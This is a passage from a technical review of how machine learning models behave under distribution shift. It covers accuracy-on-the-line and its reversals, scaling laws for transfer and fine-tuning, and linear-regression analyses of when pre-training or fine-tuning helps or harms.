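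Miller and colleagues also separated the effect of training on the source from the difficulty of the target, which the Poisson experiment could not fully do. They applied networks trained on ImageNet, unchanged, to CIFAR-10 and its re-creation. These networks had trained on neither, so their training gave them no advantage on the original. The gap between the two test sets shrank but did not disappear. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original, and part from the re-creation being harder for current methods.

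The pattern has clear exceptions. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the source scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern, and the line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, the line explained 93%, as their model of the clouds would suggest.

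Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship between source and target accuracy can reverse. If some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which makes it more accurate on the source and less accurate on the target.

An average can hide such reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. The largest such subset in a tumour dataset, with a correlation of about −0.3,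 made up 40% of the slides from one hospital. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a similar correlation made up only 6% of the images.

The method selects examples that produce a negative correlation, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. But Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one group of models and checked them with another, and neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified examples gave the same result. A hospital could reasonably choose the model with the best overall accuracy and still get one that is worse for a large group of its patients. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many standard test sets show the line because they leave out shifts that would break it by making a shortcut that worked on the source misleading.

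Language models show a similar regularity in their loss, which measures how little probability they give to the correct text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different stages of training) and found that loss on one dataset predicted loss on another along a smooth curve. Changing the pre-training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size had little or no effect. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved the curve only slightly.

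This is consistent with the x² experiment, where the architecture determined the errors outside the training range. Those networks all had the same training data and were tested on inputs well beyond it. The language models, however, were trained on broad collections of web text that probably cover much of what the tests contain, so the choice of collection determines how far the test inputs fall outside a model's training data.

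### Predicting the loss from a measured shift

Several recent studies have tried to predict the loss from the size of the shift, and their success depends mainly on what they measure. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers text datasets that combine several sources, where the link between a text's source and its label changes at test time. Worst-group accuracy on the original data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift predicted it almost linearly, but the experimenters had set that size themselves.

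*TabMF* (2026) instead learns a distance from the data. The method turns each dataset into a list of numbers and measures how far apart the source and target lists are. Across nine prediction tasks on tables, the ranking by distance closely matched the ranking by published accuracy loss (rank correlation 0.93). An existing method reached 0.85, but nine tasks are too few for the difference to mean much. A ranking also doesn't show how many points of accuracy a model will lose.

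A measure of distribution shift can miss changes that reduce performance. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a traffic-control experiment that compares how traffic is distributed across a signal's phases in training and in use. As the distance between the two distributions grew, the trained controller let a smaller share of vehicles through. But performance also fell when the distribution stayed the same and traffic became heavier or lighter than in training, a change the distance does not measure.

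The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. On the four Poisson targets it gives the same values as total variation (0.625, 0.5, 1 and 1), so it would fail there in the same ways.

### When a metric makes the loss look total

The apparent size of a loss also depends on how researchers score the answers. If a model has to produce 20 symbols and gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p²⁰. If a shift lowers p from 0.99 to 0.9, the share of completely correct answers falls from 82% to 12%. At p = 0.8 it is about 1%, though the model still gets 80% of the symbols right.

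*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argues that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow because of the metrics researchers choose. The choice of metric can also make a gradual loss under distribution shift look like a collapse.

Zhao and colleagues tested small language models on increasingly unfamiliar letter puzzles. The share of exactly correct outputs was 100% on familiar puzzles, 0.01% on new combinations of familiar steps, and 0% on the two larger shifts, so nearly all the loss came with the first shift. Edit distance, which measures the changes needed to correct an output, rose more gradually, from 0 on familiar puzzles to 0.13, 0.17 and 0.30 on the three shifts, making the error on the largest shift more than twice that on the smallest.

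The graded score can mislead too. On the new combinations, the models' intermediate steps were always right, but their final answers were almost always wrong. An edit distance of 0.13 makes these outputs look nearly correct, even though they would be useless to someone who needed the answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a similar objection for a word-unscrambling task, where edit distance correlated only weakly with the share of exact answers and did not distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

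Graded scores do not smooth out every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to improve only after pre-training loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct choice. A sudden drop in performance under shift could also be real, and the simplest way to find out is to check it against a graded score for the part of the output that matters.

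## The recovery curve and its diminishing returns

Fine-tuning has diminishing returns in two ways. Each additional target example usually reduces the error by less than the one before, and the fine-tuned model's advantage over the from-scratch control usually shrinks as target data increase. These effects are separate. For example, if the control's error with n target examples is 1/√n and the fine-tuned model's error is always half that, both curves flatten as n grows, but the fine-tuned model always matches a control trained on four times as many examples. Almost any network's learning curve flattens with more data, so the flattening is little evidence about the effect of pre-training.

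Since 2021, researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to both effects. Most are power laws, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor.

### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) measured the advantage of pre-training in units of data. They pre-trained language models of many sizes on 24 billion characters of ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and trained controls of the same sizes on Python alone. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated how much Python the control needed to reach the same loss. The effective data transferred, D_T, is that amount minus the Python used for fine-tuning, D_F. For example, if a model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters matches a control trained on 300 million, D_T is 299.7 million characters, and the sample-efficiency gain, (D_F + D_T)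 / D_F, is 1,000.

As long as Python was scarce, one formula described the results well:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 470 times D_F. The measured value was roughly 1,000 times D_F. An error of a factor of two is tolerable in a formula that covers a 10,000-fold range of model sizes, but its other estimates may be off by a similar amount.

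The exponent 0.18 describes how the advantage of pre-training shrinks as the amount of Python grows. With an exponent of 1, pre-training would multiply any amount of Python by the same number, while with an exponent of 0 it would add a fixed amount, however much Python the model saw afterwards. The fitted value is much closer to 0. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of about 6.6. For the 40-million-weight model, it drops from 470 at 300,000 characters to about 70 at 3 million.

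Larger models transferred more. Making the model ten times larger raised D_T by a factor of 2.4, about the same as fine-tuning on 100 times as much Python. With a small, fixed amount of Python, the controls stopped improving with size, while the fine-tuned models kept improving.

Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on half text and half code in other programming languages. The constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000, and the exponent on D_F fell from 0.18 to 0.096. Dividing the new formula by the old one shows that adding code multiplied D_T by about 11 at a single character of Python, by 4 at 300,000 characters, and by 2 at 300 million, if the formulas still hold at that size. They suggest that a smaller exponent means the source is closer to the target, but this is more a hypothesis than a result because they tested only two sources and one target.

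The formula fails for zero-shot transfer because it gives a D_T of zero when D_F is zero, even though a model pre-trained on text can already predict Python to some extent. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this by setting D_F to one character. For a model of GPT-3's size (175 billion weights), the formula then gives a D_T of 370 million characters. They call this estimate speculative because it extrapolates 100-fold in model size and 100,000-fold in data.

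Some of that knowledge could come from stray Python in the text. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, which was about enough to explain the zero-shot results on its own. If stray code had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, so most of the measured transfer seems to have come from the natural language in the text.

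### When pre-training starts to hurt

With enough Python data, the smallest models reached a higher loss when fine-tuned than when trained from scratch. For models with a million weights, this happened above about 100 million characters. The fine-tuned models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of that size needs to come within 1% of its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, on the idea that pre-training hardens the weights so that they adapt poorly. It is a form of negative transfer that appears when target data are abundant.

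The evidence for hardened weights is fairly weak. The researchers took their training settings from earlier work on training from scratch on text, and did little to adjust them for fine-tuning or for code. They say that better settings might have prevented the fine-tuned models' poor performance, and that large models might behave differently.

In other studies, the point at which fine-tuning loses its advantage varies widely. In the Poisson experiment, fine-tuning stayed at least slightly ahead at every amount of data tested. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) studied networks that predict the energies of materials and the forces on their atoms. Fine-tuning on 1,000 high-accuracy examples beat training from scratch on more than 10,000. The researchers extended the two trend lines until they met, and projected that the advantage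 would end at about 720,000 examples for energy and 317,000 for forces. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that the crossing point can differ by a factor of two between two outputs of the same network.

Very long pre-training can also make models adapt less well, according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). The paper's theoretical analysis implies that the damage is worst when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are misaligned. This resembles ossification, but the cause is too much source data rather than abundant target data. Nobody seems to have shown that the two share a mechanism.

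### A law with a transfer gap

*A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer* (Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2021) gives a different formula, which predicts the loss itself. The researchers pre-trained image networks on computer-rendered scenes and fine-tuned them on photographs. They wanted the formula to give sensible results in three extreme cases. With unlimited target data, the error should fall to its minimum, whatever the pre-training. With unlimited source data, it should level off above that minimum. With no pre-training, it should follow an ordinary power law in the target data. Multiplying a pre-training factor by a fine-tuning factor satisfies all three.

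Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the formula to language models:

L = (A p^−α + G) f^−β + E

- L is the loss on the target after fine-tuning.
- p is the number of pre-training steps, and f is the number of target tokens (words or pieces of words) used for fine-tuning.
- E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data the model gets, because some of the text is unpredictable. The rest of L is the reducible loss.
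- A p^−α is the part that more pre-training can remove. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks.
- f^−β is the effect of fine-tuning. A larger β means that target data reduce the loss faster.
- G is the transfer gap. As p grows without limit, A p^−α vanishes and the loss becomes G f^−β + E. More source data cannot reduce what is left, so only target data can.

Barnett loosely defines G as the maximum theoretical benefit of pre-training, which is confusing because a larger G in the equation means pre-training leaves more of the loss in place. Mikami and colleagues use "transfer gap" for a different quantity, the error floor at a fixed amount of fine-tuning data. That floor corresponds to G f^−β, so the two papers' values aren't comparable.

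Barnett took 15 checkpoints of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from five datasets. One is a fictional encyclopedia of AI-written biographies from an invented world. Two others, mathematics papers and a statistics textbook, appeared after the pre-training data were collected. The fourth, the Enron emails, was part of those data, and the fifth is the genome of a domestic cat. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from β.

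| Target dataset | G | β | E | Reducible loss removed by doubling f | Increase in f that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 8% | 280 times |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 8% | 245 times |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 10% | 78 times |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 15% | 21 times |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 4% | 126,000 times |

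Doubling f multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−β, which is 0.92 for the encyclopedia and 0.96 for the mathematics papers. Each doubling removes the same share of that loss but requires twice as many new tokens as the last. For the fully pre-trained model on the encyclopedia, the law predicts that the loss falls by 0.16 from 10 to 20 tokens, but by only 0.10 from 550 to 1,100.

The law could help a developer decide whether to spend money on more pre-training or on target data. Further pre-training still removes much of the remaining loss when G is small, as for the mathematics papers, but target data is a better use of the money when G is large, as for the encyclopedia. Long extrapolations are less certain. The 95% interval for β on the mathematics papers is 0.038 to 0.070, so halving the reducible loss could take anywhere from 20,000 to 80 million times as much data.

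### Where the law breaks down

At f = 0, the term f^−β is infinite, so the law predicts an infinite zero-shot loss, but real zero-shot losses are finite. According to Barnett's appendix, the formula simplifies one with (f + 1)^−β, which gives a finite loss of A p^−α + G + E at f = 0. But the smallest fine-tuning set had 10 tokens, so the fit never included a zero-shot measurement. We can't calculate the recovered fraction from this law because it depends on the zero-shot error.

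The law also breaks down without pre-training. With p set to zero and the constants fitted to the encyclopedia, the appendix's version gives a loss of about 122 after fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 11. The earliest checkpoint had already trained for 256 steps, so the formula was fitted without any data at p = 0.

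In the law, pre-training changes only the factor in brackets, not the exponent β. The ratio between the reducible losses of the control and the fine-tuned model is therefore the same at every f, and so is the sample-efficiency gain. But Hernandez and colleagues found that the gain falls steeply, and their result is the better guide here because they trained controls and Barnett didn't. Mikami and colleagues say that pre-training contributes little once target data are plentiful. Under their law, the absolute difference in error does vanish, but the relative difference stays the same.

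The fitted exponents may not apply to larger fine-tuning sets either. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 language models on between 200 and 1.6 million examples of translation, summarization and instruction following. On a plot with both axes logarithmic, a power law with a loss floor can only get flatter. Their curves began nearly flat and then became steeper, and they called the flat stretch the pre-power phase. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases. Lin and colleagues proposed

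L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

where D is the number of target examples and D_l stands for what the model already learned about the target in pre-training. The loss at D = 0 is B/D_l + E, which is finite. The average fitting error was 0.007, against 0.036 for the older form with the same number of constants.

The flat stretch arises because D^β is small next to D_l when there are few examples. With invented values of D_l = 20 and β = 0.5, going from 10 to 20 examples removes about 5% of the reducible loss, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 removes 26%. Each doubling removes a larger share of the reducible loss than the last, even though each additional example helps less than the one before.

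Barnett's largest fine-tuning set, at 1,100 tokens, was probably smaller than the smallest set that Lin and colleagues used, so the low values of β could partly reflect a flat stretch before faster improvement. The data can't rule this out, since even the irreducible loss, E, is poorly determined. On the encyclopedia, a version of the law without E predicted held-out results equally well.

### The cat genome

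A genome is very different from English text, yet its transfer gap is smaller than those of the encyclopedia, the textbook and the emails. Barnett expected the opposite. The proposed explanation is that the genome has a high irreducible loss and little structure to learn. Random digits would also have a small gap, because a model could quickly learn all there is to learn about them.

The constants offer some support for this. G is an absolute amount of loss, so a dataset with little reducible loss will have a small G however far it is from the source. A fairer comparison divides G by the whole bracket, A p^−α + G, at the earliest checkpoint. This gives the share of the early reducible loss that would remain after unlimited pre-training, which is 40% for the genome, 34% for the encyclopedia, 19% for the textbook, 9% for the emails and 3% for the mathematics papers. On this measure the genome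 is the most distant target, as expected. However, the choice of the earliest checkpoint is arbitrary, and the genome's results were the most erratic of the five.

The experiment can't show whether the genome really has so little structure. After 1,100 tokens, structure that takes a million tokens to learn looks the same as randomness, and the fit would include both in the irreducible loss. A small G on its own is therefore weak evidence that two distributions are close.

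### The choice of source data

For image models, the choice of pre-training data matters most when target examples are few. In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues trained about 4,000 networks with the same architecture on different pre-training collections. They fine-tuned on nine targets, including pet breeds, satellite images and diseased cassava leaves. With a few examples per class, some collections were clearly better than others. Shutterstock photographs consistently beat Wikipedia images, though the order of the other collections varied by target.

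With all the target data, most of the difference between pre-training collections disappeared. Average accuracy was 79.5% with the worst collection and 82.4% with the best, a gap of about 3 points. Networks trained from scratch averaged 65.7%, about 14 points below those pre-trained on the worst collection.

Individual datasets varied around the average. On a dataset of textures with only 120 training images per class, the best and worst collections were still 7.5 points apart. On wildlife photographs they differed by 0.06 points, but both were near 99%, so there was hardly any room for a difference.

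### Laws that include the size of the shift

None of the formulas from 2021 to 2024 includes a measure of the shift's size that researchers could calculate before fine-tuning. G and the exponent on D_F stand in for it, but researchers can only estimate them by fine-tuning many models. Several laws from 2025 and 2026 include a separate term for the shift.

In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) studied language models that switch to a new kind of text partway through training. They write the loss as the curve the model would have followed without the switch, plus a shift term that starts at zero and levels off, so the formula also covers the zero-shot point, before any training on the new text. The shift term changed more sharply when the new text was legal documents than when it was closer to the original data, and it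 was the same however long the model had trained before the switch. But its constants are fitted to each pair of datasets, so the law can describe a shift only after someone has trained a model on the new data.

Other laws use an exchange rate between source and target data. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained language models on text and then on data with images. For web documents that mix text and pictures, a mild shift, each token of earlier plain text was worth 1.34 tokens of the new data. For image captions, a large shift, it was worth only 0.013. Under an exchange rate, pre-training is equivalent to a fixed amount of target data, close to what Hernandez and colleagues found, so its advantage must shrink as real target data accumulate. The exchange rate doesn't capture the whole benefit of pre-training, because a separate shift term in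 the law also affects the loss.

The exchange rate between two kinds of training data can depend on direction. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, trained networks to reconstruct hidden parts of medical scans. One abdominal CT scan was worth 0.56 abdominal MRI scans, but one abdominal MRI scan was worth only 0.42 abdominal CT scans. An abdominal CT scan was worth only 0.04 PET scans of the head and neck. They trained the networks on one kind of scan and tested them on another without fine-tuning, so these figures describe the value of source data rather than a recovery curve.

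*Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) defines the size of a change without reference to any model's error, using ρ, the share of the information about the answer that survives after the inputs are altered, for example by rounding. When ρ falls below 1, a model needs more data to reach a given loss, and the lowest loss it can reach also rises. The law covers training on the altered data but not reusing a pre-trained model, which limits its use here. For example, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same reversible way would lose no information, so ρ would be 1, but a network pre-trained on normal images would probably still fail on the shuffled ones.

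*Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) gives a theory of linear models that includes the size of the shift directly, as the difference between two numbers that describe how the source and target inputs vary.

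## Why recovery slows as the shift grows

The scaling laws summarize recovery curves but don't explain why a larger shift should slow recovery. We can see why in linear regression, where we can derive the curve exactly. A given number of fine-tuning examples removes the same share of the initial error however large it is, so a pre-trained model that starts farther from the right answer has more error left. The calculation also shows when pre-training or fine-tuning does harm.

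### The recovery curve of a linear model

A linear model multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight and adds the results. Let w₀ be the pre-trained weights and w* the weights that give the right answers on the target. The size of the shift is the squared distance between them, δ² = ‖w* − w₀‖². If each feature independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the model's average squared error on the target before fine-tuning is δ².

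Now fine-tune on n target examples with exact labels, where n is smaller than d, until the training error is zero. With fewer examples than weights, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data. Gradient descent reaches the one closest to its starting point, a result that Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, use to analyse models that learn several tasks in sequence. The remaining error follows in four steps:

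1. Each training step on an example changes the weights by a multiple of that example's input. The total change is therefore a combination of the n inputs.
2. At zero training error, the new weights give the right answer on all n inputs. Any remaining difference from w* must be perpendicular to every one of them.
3. Fine-tuning has therefore removed the part of w* − w₀ that lies in the space spanned by the inputs, and has left the rest unchanged.
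4. The inputs point in random directions, so on average that space contains a share n/d of the squared distance.

The expected error is

Eₙ = (1 − n/d)δ²

The table applies this formula to three shifts with d = 100. The last column compares each fine-tuned model with a control trained from zero weights, on a target where ‖w*‖² = 20.

| δ² | Error at n = 10 | Recovered fraction at n = 10 | Examples needed for an error of 0.05 | Sample-efficiency gain at n = 10 |
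|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10% | 50 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% | 95 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 99.5 | 5.5 |

With a larger shift, the error is higher at the same n, the model needs more examples to reach a given error, and pre-training saves fewer examples. However, the recovered fraction is n/d regardless of the shift's size.

All three rows have the same target and differ only in the pre-trained weights, so the target's difficulty can't explain the differences between them, although it might in the Poisson experiment.

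The formula does not reproduce the diminishing returns usually seen as examples are added. Each example removes δ²/100 on average, so the tenth helps as much as the first and the recovery curve is a straight line. Diminishing returns must come from something else, such as noisy labels or features that vary by different amounts.

### When pre-training is worse than starting from scratch

A control that starts from zero weights is at a squared distance of ‖w*‖² from the target, so its expected error is (1 − n/d)‖w*‖². This agrees with the exact from-scratch formula in Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, once the noise is set to zero. Negative transfer occurs when

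δ² > ‖w*‖²

that is, when the pre-trained weights are farther from the right ones than zero is. If w₀ and w* have the same length, this happens once the angle between them exceeds 60°. The condition doesn't depend on n, so in this model extra target data can't turn harmful pre-training into helpful pre-training while n is below d. The fracture simulations on which pre-training hurt MORPH may be a case of this kind, but nobody has measured the corresponding distances.

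Updating only some of the weights during fine-tuning can limit how much performance it recovers. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) analysed linear networks with several layers, pre-trained on unlimited source data from very small initial weights. Such a network keeps only one feature, the direction of the source function. Linear probing, which trains only the final layer, can then change how strongly the network responds along that direction, but not the direction itself. If the source and target functions have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, and there is no noise, the error can't fall below sin²θ, however many target examples there are.

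At 45°, that floor is 0.5. The from-scratch control's error is 1 − n/d, so the control overtakes linear probing at about n = d/2, beyond which pre-training hurts rather than helps. With noisy labels, the control's error rises sharply near n = d, so linear probing can do better again there. Tahir and colleagues note that suitable regularization removes this rise.

They also prove that distances between the source and target data, including the Wasserstein distance, need not predict whether pre-training helps. In their model, the inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, and the benefit of pre-training depends on whether the learned features can express the target function.

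### When fine-tuning is worse than doing nothing

Real labels usually contain errors. If each label has independent noise with variance σ², a model that fits the labels exactly also fits the noise, which adds a second term to the error:

Eₙ = (1 − n/d)δ² + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

The formula holds for n up to d − 2. The first term is what fine-tuning has yet to correct, and the second is the damage from noise. Before fine-tuning, the error is δ². Fine-tuning therefore does harm when the noise adds more than the correction removes, which happens when

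δ² < σ²d/(d − n − 1)

With d = 100 and n = 20, the threshold is about 1.27σ². Fine-tuning would raise the error of a model with δ² = σ² by about 5%, to 1.05σ². It would lower the error of a model with δ² = 10σ² from 10σ² to about 8.25σ². The number of examples and the noise are the same in both cases, but the nearby model gets worse because it had little error to correct.

More examples don't help at first. The threshold rises to about 2σ² at n = 50 and 11σ² at n = 90, because when there are almost as many examples as weights, the weights have to change a lot to fit every noisy label. Once n exceeds d, the noise begins to average out, and the exact formula for the error of a model trained from scratch, excluding label noise, is σ²d/(n − d − 1). This formula also applies to fine-tuning, because the starting weights no longer matter. With δ² = 0.5σ² and d = 100, fine-tuning hurts until there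 are about 300 examples, so "few" examples in this model means few compared with the number of weights.

The harm comes from fitting the labels exactly. Moving only part of the way from w₀ to the fully fine-tuned weights can avoid it. With δ² = σ², d = 100 and n = 20, the error is lowest about 44% of the way there. It is 0.91σ² at that point, so the same examples now reduce the error at w₀ by 9%.

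Dar and colleagues achieve a similar effect by adding a penalty on the distance from the pre-trained weights. They compare this method with ridge regression, which penalizes distance from zero and uses only target data. When both penalties are set to their best size, transfer is more accurate if the two tasks are closely enough related and the source model is accurate enough. This holds even in a setting where ridge regression is the best possible method that uses only target data. In practice, a handful of target examples may not be enough to choose the size of the penalty well.

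### Evidence of harm from a few examples

The clearest experimental example is in *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of networks that work with three-dimensional scientific data. One task is to predict a porous material's band gap, which affects how the material conducts electricity. Several quantum-mechanical methods can calculate it, and they give different values for the same material. The researchers trained a network on the results of three methods and fine-tuned it on those of a fourth, so this is a concept shift, as in the linear model. The fourth method's values were close to those in the source data in one case and much higher in the other.

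Another task was to detect a specific particle decay among unrelated background collisions. The source data had 10 of these collisions per event, and the two target datasets had 50 and 90. The table gives the results for EGNN, one of the networks.

| Target | Measure | Zero-shot | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap, similar method | Mean error | 0.556 | 0.629 | 0.556 | 0.547 |
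| Band gap, distant method | Mean error | 1.099 | 0.732 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
| 50 background collisions | Accuracy | 87.65% | 84.20% | 87.05% | 87.61% |
| 90 background collisions | Accuracy | 80.99% | 77.85% | 82.09% | 83.40% |

The band-gap results match the linear prediction well. One hundred labels increased the error by 13% under the small shift and reduced it by a third under the large one. A second network showed the same pattern. The labels come from calculations, so they contain no measurement noise. However, Lin and colleagues point out in their work on learning tasks in sequence that one can treat features missing from a model as noise. Any part of the band gap that the network can't represent could therefore act as the noise in the linear model.

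The contrast could also be explained by how simple the error was to correct. The distant method's values are systematically higher, and Zou and colleagues attribute the large benefit of fine-tuning for that method to the gap between the two label distributions. A network could correct much of that error by raising all its predictions, which takes few examples. Because the size of the shift and the simplicity of the correction changed together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

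The particle results fit this pattern less well. Fine-tuning on 100 labels reduced accuracy by more than 3 points at both background levels, even though the shift to 90 collisions is larger. The expected difference appeared only with 500 labels, when fine-tuning helped on the larger shift and still slightly hurt on the smaller one. Zou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with very few labels can do harm, particularly when the shift is small, but their data support the claim of harm better than the claim about small shifts.

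Fine-tuning did this harm even though the training settings were chosen using held-out target data. Choosing them this way should have protected the model if any of the settings had left it nearly unchanged, so presumably none did.

A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives weaker evidence. Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether a few labelled examples would help. They measured how well CLIP already separated each dataset's classes. If m_T is the average distance between the text representations of the classes and m_V is the same for images, their score is

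1/m_T + 1/m_V − 2

A low score means the classes are far apart. Tuning reduced accuracy on the two datasets with the lowest scores, from 80.98% to 79.76% on aircraft and from 99.21% to 99.17% on mini-ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs. It raised accuracy on the other seven, often by a lot. Accuracy rose from 48% to 75% on satellite images and from 28% to 78% on handwritten characters.

The loss on mini-ImageNet is tiny, and a model with 99.21% accuracy has almost no room to improve, so the aircraft dataset is the only case of harm that deserves much attention. The score measures how well separated the classes are, not how far the data are from CLIP's training data, which are not public. The method froze the original weights and trained extra vectors added to the inputs and inside the network, so it is only loosely comparable to fine-tuning all the weights.

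*Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) seems to report the opposite of the linear prediction. In its simulations, the source and target networks could each be limited to some of 30 features. With no shared features, the error was 0.836 for zero-shot transfer and 0.864 for fine-tuning. With 20 shared features, the errors were 0.309 and 0.340. Fine-tuning had the lower error only when the networks shared all 30 features, at 0.061 compared with 0.069 for zero-shot transfer. If fewer shared features mean a larger shift, fine-tuning increased the error under the large shifts and reduced it under the smallest.

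However, the inputs and the rule that determined the right answers were the same in both domains. The source network explained about half the variation in the target answers even with no shared features, so it must still have had access to the features it was trained on and faced hardly any shift. Fine-tuning moved it to a different, about equally informative set of features, with 3,000 training examples instead of 8,000. The missing features probably also acted as noise. These results therefore don't test the condition for harmful fine-tuning or count against it.

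A milder version of the pattern appears in Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*. They pre-trained a transformer on synthetic sales data that encoded a manager's beliefs about demand, then fine-tuned it on a few real observations for each product. Fine-tuning was essential when the beliefs were wrong. When the beliefs were accurate, it added little but caused no reported harm, perhaps partly because they updated only a small subset of the weights.

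The experiments are fairly good evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples can make a pre-trained model worse. The evidence that this happens mainly under small shifts comes mostly from the band-gap task.

### Directions that are rare in the source

To represent a covariate shift like the one in the Poisson experiment, a linear model needs features that vary by different amounts.

Suppose the right weights are the same in the source and the target, and the source inputs have a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. Gradient descent corrects the weight along each direction at a rate proportional to the variance. With a step size of 0.1, 100 steps remove almost all the error in the first weight but less than 10% of the error in the second.

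The remaining error in the second weight hardly affects performance on the source, so the model looks fully trained there. If that weight started with an error of 1, it now adds only 0.008 to the average squared error, because the source inputs vary so little along that direction. On a target where the variance is 1 in both directions, the same weight adds 0.82, about 100 times as much.

Unequal variances also produce diminishing returns during fine-tuning. For example, if a target has variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 along three directions, and each weight has an initial error of 1, the total squared error starts at 1.11. With the same step size, and ignoring random variation between examples, it falls to 0.21 after 10 steps, 0.09 after 20 and 0.07 after 30. The first steps correct the direction that contributes most to the initial error, and later steps work on directions that contribute little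 and change slowly. If each step uses a new example, the recovery curve has the familiar shape, steep at first and then flatter.

### How much source data are worth

*The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much source data is needed to replace target data. The model is linear and sees each example once, and the same weights are optimal for both distributions. Under certain conditions, pre-training on about N² source examples is at least as good as training from scratch on N target examples, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. A million source examples could then replace about a thousand target examples. The main condition is that the source inputs also vary substantially along the directions in which the target inputs vary most.

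Fine-tuning relaxes that condition because a few target examples are enough to learn the target's strongest directions, so the source has to cover only those of moderate strength. Wu and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the target's most important direction is almost absent from the source. A second direction is common in the source but is only one of many weak directions in the target. To reach an error of ε, a model needs at least about ε^−1.5 examples from the target alone or ε^−2 from the source alone. With both, about ε^−1 of each is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

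For ε = 0.0001, these formulas give a million target examples alone, 100 million source examples alone, or 10,000 of each together. The logarithms and unknown constants are too large for these numbers to be real predictions, but the numbers show how quickly the requirements diverge. Using both datasets takes far fewer examples because a few examples from each are enough to learn a direction that would take many examples to learn from the other.

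Their simulations show recovery slowing as the source and target become less aligned. They reversed the order of the source's strongest 5, 10 or 20 directions, so that the directions most important to the target became rarer in the source. With 5 reversed, pre-training alone matched training from scratch on target data. With 10 reversed, pre-training alone was clearly worse, but a little fine-tuning closed the gap. With 20 reversed, the pre-trained model needed nearly as many target examples as the model trained from scratch to reach the same error. The correct weights also changed between the three cases, which may have affected the difficulty, but the two models in each comparison had the same target.

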